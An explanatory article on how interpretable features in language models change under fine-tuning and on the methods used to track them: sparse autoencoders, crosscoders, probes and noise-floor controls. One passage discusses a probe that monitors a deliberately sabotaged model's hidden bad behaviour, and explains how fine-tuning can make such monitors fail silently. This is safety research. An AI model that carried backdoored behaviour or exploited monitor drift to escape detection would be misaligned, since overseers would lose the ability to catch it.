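# What happens to a model's interpretable features during fine-tuning: whether they move between layers, collapse or change direction

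## What a feature is and what fine-tuning could do to it

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network after its long initial training, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of data. Developers use it to turn a general language model into a chat assistant, a programming tool or a model that declines dangerous requests. Interpretability researchers, who study networks' internal computations, have found that many concepts correspond to recognisable patterns in a network's internal numbers. They call a concept represented this way a *feature*. Since fine-tuning alters the network, it may alter its features too. A feature could stay where it was but serve a different purpose, appear at another layer, weaken, or become represented by a different pattern. New features could also appear alongside it. Which of these changes is typical remains an open question, partly because most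 studies measure only one kind.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (several thousand in mid-sized models). That vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Each layer has its own *weights*, numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its *activations*. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations.

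Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has two parts: an attention module, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector after layer ℓ, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, is a running total:

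h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn₁ + MLP₁] + [Attn₂ + MLP₂] + … + [Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ]

Here h(0) is the token's initial vector and each bracket is one layer's contribution (the formula leaves out some normalisation steps). This running total is called the *residual stream*.

Because each layer adds its output to the stream, whatever layer 10 writes is still present at layers 11 and 12 unless a later update cancels it. A feature's location can therefore mean either the layer that computes it or the layer where it is easiest to detect, and these can differ. For sentiment, the studies reviewed in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that the signal was clearest in the middle layers and declined towards the end.

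### Features as directions

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network encodes each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, state it as a sum:

a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

For an input x, a(x) is the activation vector at one layer. The vector φᵢ (phi) is the *feature direction* of feature i, and its length is how strongly the layer encodes that feature. The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, which measures how much the concept is present in x.

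The activation of the concept *yellow* might be 0.6 on the sentence "She peeled the banana", 1.5 on "a lemon-coloured taxi" and zero on "the quarterly tax return". The layer's activation vector then contains that number times φ for yellow, plus similar terms for fruit, vehicles, past tense and everything else the sentence brings in. The values for yellow over a fixed set of sentences, listed in order, make up the feature's *activation profile*. Only the last step, from the features to the layer's activation vector, is linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Working out that a peeled banana is yellow may take several layers.

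Doubling the length of φ and halving every value of f leaves a(x) unchanged, which is why *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a direction as identified only up to sign and scale. If a feature's contribution to a(x) halves on every input after fine-tuning, a researcher can say either that the feature fires half as strongly or that its direction has shrunk to half its length. These descriptions mean different things only once the researcher fixes the scale. Rescaling φ cannot produce a change that occurs on some inputs but not others.

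Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. There is good evidence for the weak version, that some concepts have a direction of their own. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts do. Some models arrange days of the week and months in a circle, and some arrange numbers in a spiral. They also argue that a claim about a linear feature is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. Their best example is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear detectors for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while detectors for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent. So if a feature seems absent after fine-tuning, the researcher may have defined it in the wrong terms.

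A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but networks appear to represent far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues named this *superposition*. The feature directions overlap a little, and the interference does little harm because most features are inactive on most inputs. Shi and colleagues give an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with value 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −½. A simple nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero removes the false readings, and the network recovers all three features from two dimensions. If all three are equally active, though, the vectors cancel to zero, and the input can't be distinguished from one with no active features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026)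 derives that, when features are sparse enough for this scheme, their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons while all of them remain accessible to the next layer.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Its usual sign, single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, can have other causes. If the hypothesis holds, feature directions are so crowded that none can turn without changing its overlap with others. Fine-tuning aimed at one concept could therefore disturb another that never appears in the training data.

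### Writing a feature and reading it

φ describes how a feature enters the activations. The feature can be read out by a later layer that uses it or by a *probe*, a small detector that a researcher fits to the activations. Both take a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, and the weights form a second vector, the *readout direction* r. Masip and colleagues require that r·a(x) ≈ f(x), meaning that the dot product of r with the activations should approximately equal the feature's value.

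In superposition, r and φ are usually different vectors. If φ for yellow overlaps with φ for fruit, a detector pointed straight along yellow also reacts to green apples, so a better detector tilts away from fruit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured this difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models. It compared directions ranging from the plain difference between the average activations with and without the concept, a common estimate of the feature direction, to a version corrected for how activations spread within each group. The best detectors ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the plain difference. The paper also tested the directions for *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations to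 change the model's behaviour. On truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the plain difference did when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. On sentiment, it steered about as well as the plain difference, and directions in between did better than both, although most of that extra gain depended on the choice of texts.

The best probe for a feature depends on the feature's own direction and on how everything else in the layer varies. Fine-tuning that only makes fruit more prominent can therefore change the direction of the best probe for yellow without changing φ for yellow. When a study compares two versions of a model, a change in the probe's direction is not enough to show that the feature changed direction.

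### Kinds of fine-tuning

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer supplies prompts and the desired responses, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those responses, token by token. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers. Each answer receives a reward score, for example from a program that checks a sum or a second model fitted to human preferences, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

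Either kind of training can use a full update, which adjusts all the weights, or *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a correction to chosen weight matrices. The correction to a matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, so W becomes W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers to set, and a LoRA correction of rank 16 has about 131,000. Whatever the input, the rank-16 correction changes that matrix's output only within a subspace of at most 16 dimensions. The effect on the whole model can span more dimensions, because LoRA usually corrects many matrices in many layers, and each layer transforms what the earlier ones have changed.

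### Five possible outcomes

Let φ and f be a feature's direction and activation before fine-tuning, φ′ and f′ the same quantities after it, and ℓ the layer. Suppose a paint manufacturer fine-tunes a general model on its catalogue and customer letters.

*Reuse* leaves φ′ ≈ φ at the same ℓ, but f′ changes or later layers use the feature differently. The yellow feature might now fire on the colour code RAL 1023, which the earlier model had not learned, or it might fire exactly as before but now lead to a product recommendation.

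*Relocation* changes ℓ. The concept keeps its meaning, but it forms at a different layer, or a probe detects it most easily at a different layer, for example layer 8 instead of layer 14.

A feature can *collapse* in two ways. It can lose strength, with the length of φ′ shrinking towards zero, or φ′ can overlap so much with other directions that no readout can separate them. In the second case, the features for yellow and orange might merge into a single warm-colour feature. Masip and colleagues track both kinds of collapse with a single number, the feature's allocated capacity.

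*Rotation* keeps the concept and the layer the same, with f′ ≈ f, but φ′ points in a different direction from φ. It need not affect the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case for word embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents words. Applying any invertible transformation to the embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow changes every direction but leaves the model's behaviour identical. We can expect directions to be comparable before and after fine-tuning only because fine-tuning starts from the earlier weights.

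A *new direction* adds a term to the sum. The fine-tuned model has a direction φ′ for "belongs to the discontinued range", and the earlier model had no direction with that activation profile at any layer.

The phrase "transformation into a new vector representation" covers both rotation and new direction. In both cases, the fine-tuned model has a vector that the earlier model lacked. After rotation, that vector represents a concept the earlier model already had, whereas a new direction represents a new concept. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers cannot currently distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that it re-encoded using the dictionary methods with which they compare models, such as sparse autoencoders and crosscoders.

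| Outcome | Direction | Strength (length of φ) | Layer | Activation profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Same | Same | Same | Changes on some inputs, or stays the same while the effect on later layers changes |
| Relocation | Open, since layers may encode one concept differently | Falls at the old layer, rises at the new one | Changes | Same, when read at the new layer |
| Collapse | Same, or leaning towards other features | Falls, or holds while overlap grows | Same | Flattens, or mixes with the profiles of other features |
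| Rotation | Changes | Roughly the same | Same | Same along the new direction, weaker along the old one |
| New direction | No earlier counterpart | Rises from zero | Wherever the feature first appears | Matches no feature of the earlier model |

These are predictions for pure cases, and real ones will often be mixed. A direction that turns towards a neighbour becomes harder to read cleanly, so rotation can cause collapse. A feature that moves to another layer may well point in a different direction there. A single training run can also affect features differently. For example, the paint company's model could reuse its feature for yellow, while its features for French poetry fade and it gains a direction for discontinued stock. An average over thousands of features would hide these differences.

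### What depends on the answer

Developers and auditors build tools on one version of a model and then apply them to the next. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected, with a ranking accuracy above 99 per cent, the inputs that triggered hidden bad behaviour in a deliberately sabotaged model. Such a probe takes little compute to run as a monitor, but whether it survives the next round of fine-tuning depends on what happens to the feature it reads. Under reuse, the probe still works, though an alarm may now mean something else. After a rotation, refitting the probe at the same layer on fresh labelled examples repairs it. After a relocation, the refit has to take place at another layer. Collapse is worse if, as Masip and colleagues argue, later layers cannot recover what a layer no longer encodes cleanly. If fine-tuning adds a new direction, the old probe cannot detect it,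 and a frozen dictionary (a sparse autoencoder trained on the earlier model and applied unchanged) has no entry for it.

We can't tell from the old tool's score alone which of these changes has happened. Suppose φ and r start as the same unit vector. If φ then turns by 60 degrees, the old readout falls to half its former value, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. It also falls to half if φ keeps its direction but shrinks to half its length. Barez and colleagues report, mostly in the context of pretraining, that probes and sparse autoencoders from one checkpoint degrade on another, but nearly every change in the table would cause this.

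Steering vectors raise the same difficulty. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics-tuned versions of the same models. Base models given vectors from a related version gained 28 to 74 per cent as much as they did from their own. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely preserves the relevant directions. The high end of that range supports this conclusion better than the low end, and even a vector that transfers well shows only that the receiving model still responds to it. The rest of the gain could be lost because the direction changed, because it moved to a different layer, or because later layers now respond differently to an unchanged direction.

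## How the same feature is found in two versions of a model

Features are not labeled, so before researchers can say that a feature moved, faded or changed direction, they have to decide which feature in the fine-tuned model corresponds to the one in the original model. Depending on the criterion they use, they count a feature as the same if it keeps its direction, its activation profile or its causal effect on the model's output.

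Matching features by direction, by activation profile and by effect can give different answers. Suppose a paint company fine-tunes a model that has a yellow feature. Before fine-tuning, the feature fires on bananas and lemon-coloured taxis and makes words such as "bright" more probable. After fine-tuning, the vector in the old direction fires on letters about discontinued products. Another vector, 60 degrees away, fires on the bananas and taxis as strongly as the original feature did. A third vector, which fires on warm colours in general, now makes words such as "bright" more probable. Judged by direction, the feature stayed in place and acquired a new use. Its activation profile suggests that it rotated, and its effect suggests that it merged with the features for orange and red. The example is contrived, but each conclusion follows correctly from its criterion.

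In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) count a feature as the same in two layers if it activates on the same inputs, even if its direction drifts. Yun and colleagues had earlier counted a feature as the same if it had the same direction in both layers.

The right criterion depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to keep using an old probe needs the direction to persist. Someone who labelled a feature "yellow" after reading the texts it fires on needs the profile to persist, and someone who suppresses a feature to change behaviour needs the effect to persist. A profile also depends on the chosen inputs. If every discontinued product in the test set is yellow, the features for "yellow" and "discontinued" have the same profile on that set.

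### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most comparisons rely on a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It learns from recorded activations, without labels. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps in this form:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

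â = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first turns the activation vector a into a list z with one number for each dictionary entry, or *latent*. To get the number for latent i, it takes the dot product of a with row i of the matrix W_enc, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets negative or small results to zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's number by that latent's vector dᵢ (column i of W_dec) and adds the results together with a constant vector. The sum, â, should be close to a. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiments on GPT-2, the dictionary had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once.

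Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active latent, so that most stay at zero. It includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening d. A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest values in z. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

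If a latent corresponds to a real feature, then dᵢ estimates its feature direction φ, the encoder row estimates its readout direction, and the values of zᵢ over a set of texts estimate its activation profile. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines these quantities in one formula. A latent contributes zᵢdᵢ to the activations. When the decoder vectors have unit length, the squared difference between two latents' contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

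error = 1 + s² − 2scρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two activation profiles, and s is the second latent's overall strength divided by the first's. Identical latents give an error of 0, and a second latent that contributes nothing gives an error of 1. Two latents with the same profile and strength but 60 degrees between them have c = 0.5, so the error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as if the second latent contributed nothing. At c = 0.7, a common cut-off for calling two latents a match, the error is still 0.6.

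Li then tested causal effect in two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points, paired their latents by direction, and removed each member of a pair from the activations in turn. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the network's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. The pass rates in three settings were 12, 41 and 70 per cent. As a check, Li made copies of each SAE with the same decoder vectors but shuffled encoder rows, so that latents fired on the wrong inputs. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 passed, so direction alone is a poor guide to what a latent does.

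The error formula, which combines direction, profile and strength, did much better. It predicted the result of the removal test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. But both latents in each of Li's pairs fed the same later layers. Fine-tuning changes those layers too, so a latent can keep its direction and profile but have a different effect, which is one form of reuse. The causal test can also miss a latent's role. Barez and colleagues note that removing a latent may change little because other latents express the same concept.

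### A frozen dictionary

The easiest way to compare the two versions is to apply the earlier model's SAE unchanged to the fine-tuned model. A researcher feeds both models the same texts and compares each latent's activations. The latents don't need to be matched first, since latent 512, for example, is the same latent in both runs.

Let yellow's direction φ have unit length, and let the SAE's encoder row for yellow point the same way, with a threshold of 0.5. Fine-tuning then turns φ by 60 degrees and changes nothing else, so the old readout keeps half of the signal. Ignoring other features, the readings are these:

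| Sentence | Yellow in the model, before and after | Frozen latent before | Frozen latent after | Latent of a new SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a lemon-coloured taxi" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| "She peeled the banana" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| "the quarterly tax return" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The banana's signal falls to 0.3, below the threshold, so the SAE sets it to zero. The taxi's signal falls by half but stays above the threshold. With the frozen dictionary, the feature seems to have weakened and become more selective, although the model represents yellow as well as before. A feature whose value never reached 1.0 would seem to have disappeared.

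An SAE trained from scratch on the fine-tuned model would learn the rotated vector. Its cosine similarity with the original vector is 0.5, below the usual cut-off of 0.7, so a researcher matching features by direction would report one lost feature and one new one. But the profiles in the table's second and last columns match, which shows that both vectors represent the same feature.

In an online discussion of SAEs applied to fine-tuned models, Taras Kutsyk pointed out that a latent from the base model's SAE can stop firing in the fine-tuned model either because the feature's direction has changed or because the model no longer represents the feature. One SAE isn't enough to determine which happened. Likewise, a latent from the fine-tuned model's SAE may never fire in the base model only because the feature had a different direction there.

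A frozen dictionary is therefore better at showing that a feature has survived than at showing how it has changed. If a latent keeps its values across many texts, the feature has probably kept both its direction and its profile. If the values fall, the feature may have rotated, collapsed or moved to another layer. Values that rise on new kinds of input suggest that the model is reusing the feature, but a new direction that overlaps with the old encoder row would also raise them. Without such overlap, a new direction shows up only as activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

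### Two separately trained dictionaries

As a remedy, Kutsyk proposed training one SAE on each version of the model and matching their latents by activation profile. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, records every latent's values and computes the correlation for each pair of latents across the two SAEs. The researcher can then match each latent to the one it correlates with most, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.

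In the 60-degree example, the old and new yellow latents have a correlation of 1 and their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.5, so the researcher can correctly report a rotation. Since profiles don't depend on a layer's coordinates, the method can also find a feature that has moved to another layer, if there are SAEs for several layers. But correlation ignores overall scale. If yellow shrank to a tenth of its strength, the correlation would still be 1, so detecting collapse also requires comparing strengths.

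Reuse is harder to recognise because a feature's old and new profiles may correlate weakly, for example if yellow now also fires on thousands of colour codes. A method that compares only profiles could then report one lost feature and one new one. Comparing directions as a second step would catch the mistake, unless the direction had changed too. Kutsyk also pointed out that an unmatched latent in the fine-tuned model proves a new feature only if the first SAE recovered every feature in the base model, which he called a strong assumption.

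One dictionary may also split a feature that the other keeps whole, for example into separate latents for pale and bright yellow. Li tried to account for this by rebuilding each latent from a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. In the setting with the most matches, the number of passing pairs rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560, so splitting explained few of the failures there.

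### Crosscoders

A *crosscoder* learns a single dictionary for both models, which removes the need to match latents afterwards. In the form that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, it reads the activations of model A (before fine-tuning) and model B (after it) together:

z = ReLU(W_enc^A a^A + W_enc^B a^B + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each latent has one value zᵢ for a given text but two decoder vectors, dᵢ^A and dᵢ^B, which reconstruct the two models' activations separately. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss for two models, which in the notation used here is:

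L = ‖a^A − â^A‖² + ‖a^B − â^B‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ^A‖ + ‖dᵢ^B‖)

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two vectors, one from each model, which pushes unneeded vectors to zero and produces latents that belong to one model only. Suppose a latent has a useful vector of length 1 in model B and a leftover vector of length 0.1 in model A. The leftover adds 0.1 to the summed penalty. If the penalty treated both vectors as one long vector, the total length would be √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, so the leftover would add only about 0.005.

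Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write out the usual measure of this, the *relative decoder norm*:

Δᵢ = ‖dᵢ^B‖ / (‖dᵢ^A‖ + ‖dᵢ^B‖)

A Δ near 0 means the latent is specific to the earlier model, 0.5 means it is equally strong in both, and a value near 1 means it is specific to the fine-tuned model. If a feature's vector shrinks from length 1 to 0.25, Δ is 0.2. After the 60-degree turn, an ideal crosscoder would have a single yellow latent with Δ = 0.5 and a cosine of 0.5 between its two decoder vectors, correctly indicating a rotation.

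Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of a small model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. The relative norms clustered near 0, 0.5 and 1. Among the shared latents, the cosines between decoder vectors peaked near 1 but had a broad tail that extended below zero. In simulations with known features, larger rotations lowered the cosines, which supports reading that tail as rotation. They describe the latents in this tail as "same features, used differently", which is confusing here because reuse in this article's sense leaves the direction unchanged.

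A crosscoder has trouble with features that fire on different texts before and after fine-tuning, because each latent has a single value for both models. In another simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, features that seldom fired together in the two models appeared as separate latents, some specific to each model. A feature that is reused on different texts after fine-tuning can therefore look like a lost feature and a new direction. The sparsity penalty can also create false model-specific latents. If the crosscoder is trained on only one layer of each model, a feature that has moved to another layer will also look lost.

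A shared latent may still matter to one model and not to the other. Bayazit and colleagues studied this in *pretraining*, the long initial training before any fine-tuning. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from each of three language models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, all with about a billion weights, and then estimated how much each latent contributed to choosing the correct verb form. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also used crosscoders to align features between pretraining snapshots.

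Take the opening "The keys to the cabinet", where "are" is correct and "is" is wrong. The paper measures the model's preference as m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct), then sets one latent to zero and measures m again. The increase in m is the latent's *indirect effect*. If the probabilities were 0.6 for "are" and 0.2 for "is", and removing the latent makes both 0.4, then m rises from −1.10 to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. In practice, the study approximated this number from gradients instead of removing every latent in turn. The *relative indirect effect* (RelIE) then has the same form as the relative decoder norm:

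RelIEᵢ = |IEᵢ^B| / (|IEᵢ^A| + |IEᵢ^B|)

If the same latent has an indirect effect of 0.37 at the later checkpoint, its RelIE is about 0.25. With three checkpoints, the measure gives each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, a latent for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. A latent for prepositions had nearly all its effect at the last checkpoint. A latent for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so its importance fell and then recovered. Comparing any two of the checkpoints would have missed this pattern.

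RelIE uses absolute values, so it doesn't detect a change of sign. A latent that helps the correct verb at one checkpoint and hinders it equally at another scores 0.5. RelIE is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of the effects. Bayazit and colleagues reduced this second problem by examining only the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

### Probes and differences of means

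In the last method, the researcher chooses a concept, such as yellow, collects sentences with and without it, and runs them through both models. In each model, the *difference of means* between the two sets of activations estimates φ, and a probe trained on the same sentences estimates a readout direction. The labels define the feature, so there are no latents to match. Repeating the analysis at every layer can show whether the feature has moved.

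In the 60-degree example, the differences of means before and after fine-tuning have the same length and a cosine of 0.5, which again indicates rotation. If the vector after fine-tuning is shorter but points the same way, the feature has lost strength.

This method is sensitive to the choice of examples. Suppose the directions for fruit and yellow are at right angles and both vectors have length 1, but the yellow sentences contain 0.2 more fruit on average than the others. The difference of means is then 1 part yellow and 0.2 parts fruit. If fine-tuning triples the strength of fruit and leaves yellow alone, the difference becomes 1 part yellow and 0.6 parts fruit. The estimated direction has turned by about 20 degrees, although the direction for yellow hasn't changed. Probes can turn for a similar reason, as noted earlier.

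Labelled examples can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to label. Even for a labelled concept, such as "belongs to the discontinued range", a probe may succeed on the earlier model by combining features for dates and colours, so its success doesn't show that the concept already had its own direction. If the probe fails at every layer, that is better evidence for a new direction, provided that the researcher defined the concept in the right terms ("my stone" rather than "black stone", in the Othello example).

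None of the four methods reveals a change in how later layers use a feature unless the researcher also removes or alters the feature and measures the result. The other changes would appear as follows:

| Outcome | Frozen dictionary | Two SAEs matched by profile | Crosscoder on one layer | Probe or difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse on new inputs | Old latent fires on them | Weak match, may look like one loss and one gain | May split into model-specific latents | Visible only if the labelled examples include those inputs |
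| Relocation | Looks like fading | Visible if SAEs cover several layers | Looks like loss | Visible if fitted at every layer |
| Collapse | Latent weakens | Strength falls, or the match disappears | Relative norm falls below 0.5 | Shorter vector or lower accuracy |
| Rotation | Looks like fading or loss | High correlation, low decoder cosine | Relative norm near 0.5, low decoder cosine | Vector turns, but a correlated concept can cause the same turn |
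| New direction | No latent for it | No partner, as when the first SAE missed the feature | Relative norm near 1 | Visible only for a concept chosen in advance |

### Why good reconstruction does not identify features

An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well without having found the model's features. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) show why in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, using an autoencoder without the nonlinear step. The columns of W are k dictionary vectors of unit length at right angles to one another. The encoder computes z = Wᵀa from the activation vector a, and the decoder returns Wz = WWᵀa.

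Now let Q be any orthogonal matrix of size k by k, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which QQᵀ = I. Replace the dictionary W with WQ. The reconstruction becomes

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀa = WQQᵀWᵀa = WWᵀa

which is identical for every input. But the latents have changed to z′ = Qᵀz. If the first dictionary had one latent for yellow and another for fruit, an input that was purely yellow had z = (1, 0). After a turn of 45 degrees, the same input gives two latents with values of 0.71 and −0.71, and neither of them stands for yellow. Reconstruction error determines the subspace that the dictionary spans and leaves open which vectors inside it are the features.

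Good reconstruction by a frozen SAE also doesn't show that individual features stayed in place. Gupte and colleagues show that, in the linear case, the extra error from reusing the old dictionary depends on the angles between the old subspace and the best new one. If features only rotate within the old subspace, the extra error is zero.

Their experiments showed a related effect in real SAEs. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds on the models' own output, and trained control copies on the same amount of real text. After each round, they updated the original SAE to fit the changed model, which largely restored its reconstruction. On Pythia, probes limited to the best few latents still performed worse than in the control, but probes using all latents recovered, so the information was still there but had spread over more latents. The results for Gemma varied by layer. The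 derivation shows only that such spreading is possible.

Sparsity removes much of this freedom. In the example, the original latents (1, 0) have a penalty of 1 and the turned ones a penalty of 1.41, so the penalty would push training toward the original. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem about when two dictionaries must match. Suppose both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k features per input, and in neither do two different combinations of k features produce the same activation vector (the *spark condition*). If the data cover enough combinations, the dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their vectors. In a simulation with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, a TopK SAE recovered the true directions with an average cosine of about 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary SAE.

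Language models don't fully meet these conditions. Nobody knows how many features a layer has or how many are active at once, and no SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. The theorem's guarantee also uses a set of k × C(n, k)² inputs, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. That is 940,800 inputs for the simulation, but for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a real model. A set this large is sufficient but not strictly necessary, since the simulated SAE did well with only 50,000 inputs.

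Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give the general requirements for one-to-one recovery in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Two runs must share the same objective, train on enough data and come close to the best possible solution, and there must be only one best dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated a case where the last condition fails, using data generated from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs with different starting points found the other 80 almost every time. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of vectors describe the plane about equally well.

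### The noise floor

Any comparison of two SAEs therefore has a *noise floor*, the amount of change it shows when the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured it by training SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared 42 per cent of them on Pythia-160M, and two with 131,000 each shared 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

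Suppose two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model share only 42 per cent of their latents. If an SAE trained before fine-tuning and another trained after it share 40 per cent, nearly all of the apparent change is noise, so the low match rate is weak evidence that fine-tuning replaced most of the features.

Later studies found more agreement. Song and colleagues report an average cosine of about 0.80 between the matched latents of TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75 per cent of the time. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in nearly every run, and 10 per cent in almost none. These results are compatible with the 42 per cent because Song and colleagues measured average similarity rather than the share of latents that matched, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared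 only decoder vectors, in a smaller dictionary and a different model.

The type of SAE matters too, but the evidence conflicts on which type is more consistent. TopK SAEs were more consistent in Song and colleagues' simulation. On real models, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more often, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiments, fewer than 1 per cent of the latents in an SAE with this penalty were unstable, but it explained only 83 to 86 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the main TopK version.

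Training SAEs on more data keeps raising the agreement between them long after reconstruction has stopped improving much. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. An SAE trained only on a small fine-tuning corpus could therefore differ greatly from the earlier one for lack of data. But more data didn't eliminate the disagreement on GPT-2, where the share of unstable latents levelled off near 8 per cent even at 10 billion tokens.

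Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents span much the same subspace from one run to the next, as in the simulation with the shared plane, so they are not simply errors. They are also less important than stable latents. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. The noise floor may therefore be lower for common features than for features overall. But fine-tuning on a narrow subject could mostly affect rare features, for which SAEs are least reliable.

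A convincing label doesn't show that a latent would reappear in another SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, although few of the latents reappeared between runs. A more useful control is to train a second SAE on the unchanged model and report how many latents match between the two. Starting both SAEs from the same weights can reduce the mismatches caused by SAE training itself. To isolate the effect of a particular kind of fine-tuning, the comparison also needs a model that received the same amount of further training on ordinary text, as in the experiment by Gupte and colleagues, because any further training may shift features to some extent.

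## The view that features stay where they are and are used differently

On this view, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and how later layers use them, while their directions and layers stay the same. Early evidence came from image recognition, where Zhou, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned an object-recognition network to recognise scenes (*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, 2017). Of the 256 units (single coordinates of the activations) in its last convolutional layer, 139 still detected the same concept afterwards and 117 had switched to another. By 2024, researchers had found that an SAE trained on a base language model (one that has only been pretrained) usually reconstructs the activations of the chat model made from it about as well as an SAE trained on the chat model. Gemma v1 2B was an exception, and its weights had changed unusually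 far during fine-tuning.

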